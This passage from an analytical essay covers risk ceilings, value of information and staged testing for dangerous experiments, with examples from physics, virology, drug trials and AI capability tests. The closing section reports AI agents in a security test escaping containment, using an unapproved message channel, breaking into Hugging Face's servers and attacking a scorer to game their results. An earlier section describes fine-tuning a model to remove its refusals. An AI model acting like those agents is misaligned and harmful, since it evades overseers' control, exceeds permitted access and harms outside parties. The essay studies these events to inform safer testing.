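Critics told Kent that such a strict ceiling would stop all science. Kent replied that physicists could almost certainly have greatly lowered the bound on the collider's risk with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments, had they taken the problem seriously. Other critics compare man-made risks with natural ones, such as the 1 in 100 million chance each year that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. But man-made risks add to the natural ones, which nobody chose.

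### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one). Almost any ceiling on risk would permit an experiment with so small a chance of disaster.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), by the Oxford researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, examines whether to believe such a figure. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound, but we want to know the probability of disaster whether or not that argument is sound.

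Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the disaster can happen in two ways, and we add their probabilities. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is P(X|not A) × P(not A). Therefore

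P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had claimed 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the answer would still be one in a million. Beyond a certain point, a smaller claimed risk makes no difference, and only a more reliable argument helps.

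A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and plenty of flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although they know that a mistake can kill. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the whole argument would be about 0.3%.

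An estimate can also be wrong because its model is incomplete, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy, though its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The strangelet argument had a flaw too. In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. But by then the collider had been running for five years with a safety report that relied on the flawed argument.

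When an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, allowing for mistakes in the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. A flawed argument could just as easily overstate the risk as understate it if the claimed risk were 50%.

Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible route from the pencil to the disaster, so *not* dropping it is equally likely to end the world and the two risks cancel out. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is wrong and we should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

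The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues concede that they have very little idea what it is for the collider, and their figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. The true figure could be far lower, because the theoretical case against strangelets may still hold even if the argument from the Moon fails. The formula can't resolve this uncertainty, but it gives the experimenters a reason to look for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first.

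CERN's later review of its Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that microscopic black holes would not be dangerous, each covering a gap left by the one before. Several physical theories predict that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth if they could. If they were stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

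AI developers are in a weaker position. Suppose the tester with the copied web shop writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that her test is safe enough in its setting. She claims a one in a million chance that the model escapes and does serious harm. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that her argument is flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance of such harm. The risk is then about 1 in 1,000.

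Both of the reviewer's figures are invented but plausible. Agents in OpenAI's tests did find a way onto the internet, and we have no evidence about what happens when a new model escapes that compares to the few billion years of cosmic-ray collisions we have for collider experiments. An agent trained to break into computers may also search for holes in a safety argument, which gold nuclei don't do.

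### Two estimates of the same danger

In 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and showed how one might calculate the risk for flu per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year.

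| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accidental infections in US high-security laboratories | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years, about 0.2% a year |
| Chance that an infected worker starts a global outbreak | 5% to 60% |
| Resulting chance of a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year |
| People infected in a pandemic | 24% to 38% of 7 billion |
| Share of them who die | 1% to 60% |

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied these estimates to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. They also wrote that a pandemic would kill at least 2 million people, although their own inputs give about 17 million, and they later corrected their figures. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but it is the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warn even careful people can make in a risk assessment.

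The estimate could be too high, because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, staff may be vaccinated, and a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because laboratories in some other countries have looser standards.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who ran experiments of this kind, started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory. According to a passage quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, he concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is once every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

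In a third estimate, reported in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the consultants Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. Because this range covers the whole country, the risk it implies per laboratory is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but it is still far higher than Fouchier's.

When estimates differ this much, the exact height of the ceiling matters much less than whose estimate the committee uses. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is 200,000 times the ceiling of 0.01 expected deaths a year. With Fouchier's figure, a pandemic that kills 17 million people contributes about 0.0005 expected deaths a year, or about a twentieth of the ceiling. Making the ceiling ten times stricter or a thousand times looser would not change either result. So the ceiling does not constrain experimenters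 if the committee accepts whatever estimate they submit.

Trusting Fouchier a little more also wouldn't bring the experiment under the ceiling. Suppose the committee is 99% sure that he is right and assigns the remaining 1% to the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. The chance of a pandemic is then about one in a million a year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate, and the expected toll is about 17 deaths a year. To get under the ceiling, the committee would have to be more than 99.999% sure of Fouchier's calculation, and hardly any calculation about human error in laboratories deserves that much confidence.

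The committee can still ask why the estimates differ. Much of the gap depends on how well the extra precautions work, which people can investigate, for instance by counting infections in laboratories that use them. Until someone does, the committee should base its decision on the higher estimate.

### When nobody can give a number

Deciding whether the risk of disaster is small enough requires estimating its probability, and AI researchers have no agreed way to do that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Nuclear engineers start from an accident, such as a damaged reactor core, work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it, and give each failure a probability. They can do this because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose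 model that people use for many different tasks, and the model's errors may be hard to spot in its output.

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the risk. One is to write out scenarios step by step, from the model to the harm, and estimate the probability of each step. The other is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it, so a new test result also changes the later estimates. Both rely on experts for many of the probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for these estimates, but there is no consensus on which methods qualify.

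Bethe would have had some sympathy with the objection that a numerical ceiling is useless for AI, or worse, that it invites people to make up numbers, as Compton apparently did. He thought the Los Alamos analysis did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities, because the physics showed no plausible way for the atmosphere to ignite. But AI developers who decline to give a number have no theory like that, and decline because they don't know how large the risk is.

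Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that never states how much risk it accepts still makes that decision through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then have trouble examining it.

A rough estimate is often enough. If the ceiling for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year, and nobody can make a convincing case that an experiment's risk is below 1 in 1,000, then the experiment fails by a factor of 100,000. It would still fail if the true risk were 1 in 50,000. Showing that an experiment is over a ceiling is much easier with crude numbers than showing that it is under one, and this asymmetry is appropriate when the people at risk haven't agreed to the experiment.

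At present, probably no developer could show that an experiment with a plausible route to a million deaths is under the ceiling, and some of the experiments the ceiling blocks would have made people safer. Suppose a test has a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people but would certainly prevent a separate, equally large disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The ceiling is wrong to forbid this test. But any developer can describe its own work this way, and a committee can't check the claimed benefit any better than it can check the risk.

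The developer can often avoid the problem by limiting the possible harm, which doesn't require estimating a probability. Anthropic did this when it kept its shopkeeping agent away from payments. In a test of hacking skills, the developer could remove the network connection instead of estimating how likely the model is to find it.

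## Whether to experiment now, experiment more safely or wait

A risk ceiling can only rule an experiment out. For an experiment under the ceiling, a committee still has to decide whether the result is worth the remaining risk, and whether a safer version or a delay would be better. The **value of information** is how much we can expect our decisions to improve from knowing an experiment's result. If no possible result would change what anyone does, the information has no value in this sense.

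### What a dangerous test is worth

Suppose a developer has a finished model that is dangerous with probability p. On some common scale of benefit and harm to society, releasing a safe model gains 100, releasing a dangerous one loses 1,000, and holding the model back gives 0. (All these figures are invented.) Without a test, releasing the model has an expected value of

100(1 − p) − 1,000p.

At p = 0.2 this comes to 80 − 200 = −120, so the developer should hold the model back and get 0. A perfect test would have an 80% chance of showing that the model is safe, in which case the developer could release it and gain 100. Otherwise the developer would hold it back. The expected value with the test is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the test is worth 80.

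But the test may be dangerous too. Suppose that testing a dangerous model has a probability q of causing a disaster with a loss of 10,000, perhaps because the model gets out. At p = 0.2, the expected loss from testing is 0.2 × q × 10,000, or 2,000q. The developer should run the test only if this is less than the test's value of 80, so q must be below 0.04. At p = 0.5, the test is worth 50 and the expected loss is 5,000q, so q must be below 0.01.

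| Chance that the model is dangerous (p) | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Limit on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 50 | 10% |
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | Either | 91 | 10% |
| 20% | Hold back | 80 | 4% |
| 50% | Hold back | 50 | 1% |
| 90% | Hold back | 10 | 0.1% |

The test is worth most when p is 1 in 11, because at that probability releasing the model and holding it back have the same expected value. Fried required this kind of tie, but even then the developer shouldn't run the test if q is 15%.

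In this example, thinking that a model is probably dangerous is a reason to be much stricter about the test, though some may see it as a reason to run one. As p rises above 1 in 11, the developer is less likely to end up with a safe model to release and more likely to be testing a dangerous one.

### A weaker test that is safer

At p = 0.2, suppose the perfect test has a q of 0.03. It is worth running, but only just, since 80 − 60 leaves a net value of 20. The developer could instead run a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models and has a q of only 0.003. (Neither test ever fails a safe model.) The safer test misses a dangerous model 2% of the time, which costs 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the expected cost of a disaster during the test falls to 6. Its net value is

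80 − 20 − 6 = 54.

The less accurate test is therefore much better. It could miss about a quarter of dangerous models and still beat the perfect one.

It is better still for the developer to run the safer test first and give the perfect test only to a model that passes. The second test then catches the dangerous models that the first one missed. Dangerous models rarely reach the second test, so it adds only 0.02 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 6 to the expected loss. The net value is 80 − 6 − 6 = 68. This assumes that models which slip past the first test are no more likely than others to cause a disaster in the second, which may be too hopeful if they passed because they could tell they were being tested.

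Experimenters arguably have a duty to look for a safer test. The second principle of the Nuremberg Code requires an experiment to yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Lipsitch and Galvani list safer alternatives to creating dangerous flu viruses. Researchers can simulate the virus's proteins on a computer, study single proteins or viruses that cannot reproduce, or alter seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity.

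Lipsitch and Galvani argue that these methods are also more informative, because a mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes. Some mutations that allowed engineered strains of H5N1 bird flu to bind to human receptors did not have that effect in more recent strains. Researchers may therefore learn little about other viruses by making one dangerous virus, whereas the cheaper methods let them compare many. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that fully understanding how flu spreads between people will eventually require work on whole viruses.

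US guidance on funding such research includes a similar principle. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records the requirement that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" that would answer the same question at less risk. The words "equally efficacious" greatly weaken the principle. In the example, the safer test misses one dangerous model in ten, so it is not equally efficacious and the developer could go straight to the perfect test. Yet the perfect test's extra accuracy adds only 20 in benefit, while its extra danger adds 54 in harm. Lipsitch and Galvani would have a committee compare the additional benefits with the additional risks, which gives the right answer here.

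The words "the same question" are also a problem. Virologists may have to make a strain that spreads between ferrets to learn which mutations would let a particular strain do so. But if their aim is to protect people from the next pandemic, they could work on a universal flu vaccine instead. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises the US principle for overlooking that different experiments can promote the same values. An AI developer could also define its question so narrowly that only the dangerous test will answer it. A committee should therefore find out which decision depends on the result. A company may need a risky test to learn whether a model can escape from its network, but it may be able to decide against connecting the model to the network without running that test.

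### Starting with a small dose

When researchers first test a new drug in people, they reduce the danger by dose escalation. They give a few volunteers a dose well below the one that seemed harmless in animals, and increase it only if the volunteers stay well. An AI developer who runs a weaker test before a stronger one follows the same principle.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at a London hospital received TGN1412, an experimental antibody meant for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The staff dosed them minutes apart. According to *TGN1412*, all six reacted severely because their immune cells rapidly released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines. *Living in LALA land?* reports that their lives were in danger and some suffered permanent injury.

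The researchers had set the starting dose at a fraction of the dose that animal tests suggested would be harmless. But the molecule that the antibody targets differs slightly between monkeys and humans, which may explain why the drug was so much more potent in people. The monkeys had released cytokines too, though at low levels, which was a warning. *TGN1412* also criticises the researchers for doing too few laboratory tests on human cells, which would have put nobody at risk.

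Any first trial can get the dose wrong, because the dose is based on a prediction. Spacing out the volunteers limits the harm even when that prediction is wrong. If the staff had waited a day after dosing the first man, they would have seen his reaction and spared the other five. If no one had reacted badly, dosing one man a day would still have added less than a week to the trial.

An AI developer can run one agent for a day before running hundreds, add tools one at a time, and open any network connection last. If OpenAI had staggered the start of its cybersecurity tests, staff might have had a chance to notice the first few agents that attacked Hugging Face. For a training run, the developer can train smaller models first, which helps to the extent that they predict how a larger one will behave.

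Escalation protects people only if harm appears soon after the step that causes it and the first harm is small enough to recover from. In the London trial, it would have protected five of the six men. It is less reliable for AI, because an agent that behaves well with nine tools may do great damage when given a tenth.

### What waiting is worth

Sometimes a developer can learn what it needs to know by waiting. Two papers showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The mistake is to treat the average outcome as if it were certain and decide at once.

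If p is 0.05, releasing the developer's model today has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45, so a developer who looks only at the average will release it. But suppose that other researchers will find out within a year, at no risk, whether the model is dangerous, and that a year's delay reduces the benefit of a safe model from 100 to 90. If the developer waits, it will release the model only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice that of releasing it today. Waiting would still be slightly better if the delay halved the benefit.

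If the year brought no new information, the developer would face the same risk for a smaller benefit, with an expected value of 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, and should release the model today. The new information therefore makes waiting worth 50 more. Economists call this difference the **quasi-option value**, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that it is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion.

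The case for waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after a year, and the harm would stop at once. Releasing today would then be better than waiting if a dangerous model did less than 190 of harm in that year. At 190, the expected value of releasing today is 95 − 0.05 × 190 = 85.5, the same as that of waiting.

Arrow and Fisher accepted that irreversible actions can be justified if their immediate benefits outweigh the value of waiting. Their result holds for all-or-nothing choices, or when benefits rise in proportion to the size of the project. When people can choose how much to do and the benefits aren't proportional, the prospect of learning more isn't always a reason to delay.

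Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, discuss cases where only the project itself can provide the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to learn whether there is enough oil to sell, so its uncertainty is a reason to drill some wells. But Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common than they seem, since the main uncertainty is usually about environmental damage, and biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. They add that how much drilling uncertainty can justify depends on how much is needed to get the information, so if one well is enough, uncertainty about the oil can't justify drilling fifty.

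AI developers face some uncertainties that they can reduce by waiting and others that they can reduce only by experimenting. A developer that waits can benefit from research on how models work inside, or from better containment, neither of which requires a dangerous test. But Anthropic had to test its agent in a real shop to learn that it would agree to an illegal onion contract. The shop was a cheap experiment, comparable to drilling one exploratory well.

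### Two economic models of AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to AI adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If so, a disaster will strike at some unknown time, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting where it could do the least damage, and to speed up later.

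In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. It would cost each sector using the technology between one and five times its output, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is still coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one.

In this model, if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best policy takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. If the technology will bring enormous benefits for a very long time, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. Private firms would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

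These long delays depend partly on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, however much they use the technology. They acknowledge that if early use taught people about the dangers, it could be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first. The surprising result about faster growth also holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds what the technology produces there. With smaller damage, faster growth means faster adoption, although gradual adoption is still best.

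The model also treats AI as a single technology whose danger is unknown but fixed. But developers keep releasing more capable systems, and a safe year with this year's systems is weaker evidence that next year's will be safe, so learning by waiting is slower than in the model.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead assumes that people learn about an algorithm's harm by using it. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited group, which may reveal how much it harms other people. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but also causes more of it. The developer bears only a small part of the harm and is more optimistic about it than the rest of society. Without regulation, it will therefore run too large a trial or release the algorithm to everyone without one.

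A tax doesn't solve this problem. If developers pay for damage afterwards, the optimists expect to pay very little and go ahead. A tax in advance would have to be higher for optimists, who would then pretend to be pessimists. In the model, the regulator does best by setting the size of the trial, then using the results to decide whether to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. When the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately.

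When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their model, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks. Guerreiro and colleagues now point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

But required trials are useful in this model only if the regulator can undo the first release. If it can't, the best policy is to skip the trial and allow the algorithm if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and forbid it otherwise. A company can end a limited release by cutting off users' access, but it can't do that with an AI model that people have downloaded or that has escaped from a test. This result therefore supports trials like Project Glasswing much better than it supports tests that could let a dangerous AI model out.

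A regulator may also know nothing about how a developer learns about risks. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) finds that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments is then enough to achieve the best worst-case outcome. Like a risk ceiling, the quota limits the damage even if the regulator has misjudged the developer.

### The case for going ahead

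In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, accepts that AI carries serious risks but says that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning through use can justify faster adoption if people can reverse it. Altman's view is reasonable for mistakes that a company can correct, such as the unwise discounts at Anthropic's office shop, but much weaker for harm that nobody can undo.

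A better argument for risky tests is that people may use the model even if it isn't tested. In the worked example, the developer holds back an untested model when p is 0.2. If it would release the model instead, the expected value without a test is −120 rather than 0. The perfect test is then worth 200, and the limit on q rises from 0.04 to 0.1. An outside institute could fairly use this argument if it has no power to stop the release but the developer would act on its results. The developer can't use the argument, because it is free to hold the model back and can't justify a dangerous test by threatening to do something worse.

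If the model is already public, a test can't prevent its release. The value of the test then depends on what else people can do with the result, such as fixing the software the model can break into.

It may also be better for AI to fail early, while it is weak. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would only fall from higher up. If a serious AI failure is equally certain, and AI keeps getting more powerful, then safety measures that postpone the first failure will also make it worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe.

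Someone could use similar reasoning to defend risky experiments on today's models, before more powerful ones arrive. Early disasters sometimes make people more careful. After the TGN1412 trial, an expert group's recommendations considerably affected later first trials in humans.

But the climber's early fall is better only because it ends the climb. AI developers might carry on after an early failure, and its harm would then add to the harm of later failures. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first attack will be a bigger one, but we should obviously still save it. They reply that AI may be different, because a disaster on the scale of the village might lead people to protect the town.

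A great deal therefore depends on whether people would learn from an early failure, and Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful. They consider whether a worse first failure might teach people more, but answer that institutions may apply such lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. They also define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so even an early one would be large. On the scale of the worked example, an early failure that does 1,000 units of harm is worth having only if it lowers the chance of a later disaster, one that does 10,000, by more than ten percentage points.

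Their argument also has less force against measures that limit the damage, such as padding at the bottom of the cliff. They object to ordinary measures like this only if the measures speed up AI development, though they doubt that padding could save us from the most powerful systems. Containment is more like padding than chalk, and it lets experimenters learn from a failure that hurts nobody outside the test. Even when experimenters can't learn about a danger without someone getting hurt, they rarely need many victims to learn about it. One volunteer's reaction at the London hospital would have been enough to stop the trial.

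## Testing dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed

AI companies train the models they sell to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that block such requests or the answers to them. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that it can but its safeguards stopped it. If the model can do the task, its safety depends on those safeguards, which people find ways around.

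Refusals can make a model's test scores misleading, as one of OpenAI's biology tests shows. The test asks for long written answers about biological threats, and human experts score about 20%. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter. The released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing and gave it extra practice in biology, and its score rose above the experts'.

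The safer test in the previous section's example missed one dangerous model in ten, but a test that counts refusal as inability could miss nearly all of them.

### Training a model to do its worst

Wallace and colleagues did this work at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

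According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The altered model improved a lot in biology. Still, it scored below o3 on all except one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and the company had rated o3, an earlier model, below High. The altered model was generally the best open model, but on most tests another open model already came close to gpt-oss. The extra training helped little in hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High, and the company released gpt-oss.

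Removing the refusals made a difference only in biology, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Testers can check for this with little effort by counting the original model's refusals first.

OpenAI had a good case for running this experiment. It couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it, and attackers could then have done the same retraining in secret. OpenAI kept the altered versions private and published only an outline of the method. But the case depends on OpenAI's plan to release the model, and the company was free to drop that plan.

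Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. They also point out a problem with judging a model by how much danger it adds beyond existing models. Each developer can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last release and truthfully say that it added little, until open models have become very dangerous.

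The hacking version had a web browser during its training. OpenAI blocked the sites that held solutions and saw no cheating, and the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. This loose containment was adequate for a model that gave up easily and often mishandled its tools, but a year later OpenAI was testing far more persistent models.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether untrained people could carry out a model's advice in a laboratory, which written tests can't show. They ran a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and 77 the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five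 tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The gap could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

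The trial was too small to be very reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The models are also now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

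Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a much larger effect in a study done entirely on computers. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also tried. The two results are compatible, because a model can supply knowledge much more easily than manual skill. Almost 90% of Zhang's participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Switching the classifiers off for the laboratory trial may therefore have added less danger than it seems.

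Trials like these look like good candidates for classical equipoise, since they have volunteers, written consent, an ethics board and random assignment to two groups. Experts' expectations were also recorded. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known.

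| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster leaned clearly towards the AI group doing better. In a drug trial, that might have worried a committee, because half the patients would be getting a treatment most experts thought inferior. Freedman's test is whether either group gets worse care, but neither group in this study was getting care, and nobody's health depended on growing cells successfully. The volunteers did need protection from laboratory accidents, which is a matter of net risk, and Hong and colleagues gave them safety training.

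People outside the trial had more at stake than its participants. The trial might have taught a dangerous skill to the wrong person, or its publication might have shown others how to get the most from AI. The researchers restricted the models to study sessions and study devices, and nobody carried out the whole process from start to finish. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing. The board was not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Even so, the trial would probably pass the adapted equipoise test, because the safer alternative, written tests, couldn't answer the question.

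The experts' disagreement was another reason the answer was worth having. Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The change in the median was modest, but a surprising result in the other direction would have moved it more. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

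### The test that reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a flaw in real software into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that stop customers from using the models for hacking. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research model that it never intended to release. For safety, the company relied on containment. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" in its first statement after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

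The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident were still unaware of the channel |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
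| 4–6 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff found signs of a break-in | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws they knew about |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | The tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | The tests continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | Staff stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

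About a week after the break-in, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, still unaware of its agents' role, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and that the company brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. To work out what had happened, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their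 safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model instead. Safeguards therefore hindered the response to an attack carried out by models for which OpenAI had switched safeguards off.

The test had also stopped measuring what OpenAI wanted to know. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research found the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. The scorer OpenAI was using didn't check whether answers were legitimate, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

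### Who was uncertain, and who should have been

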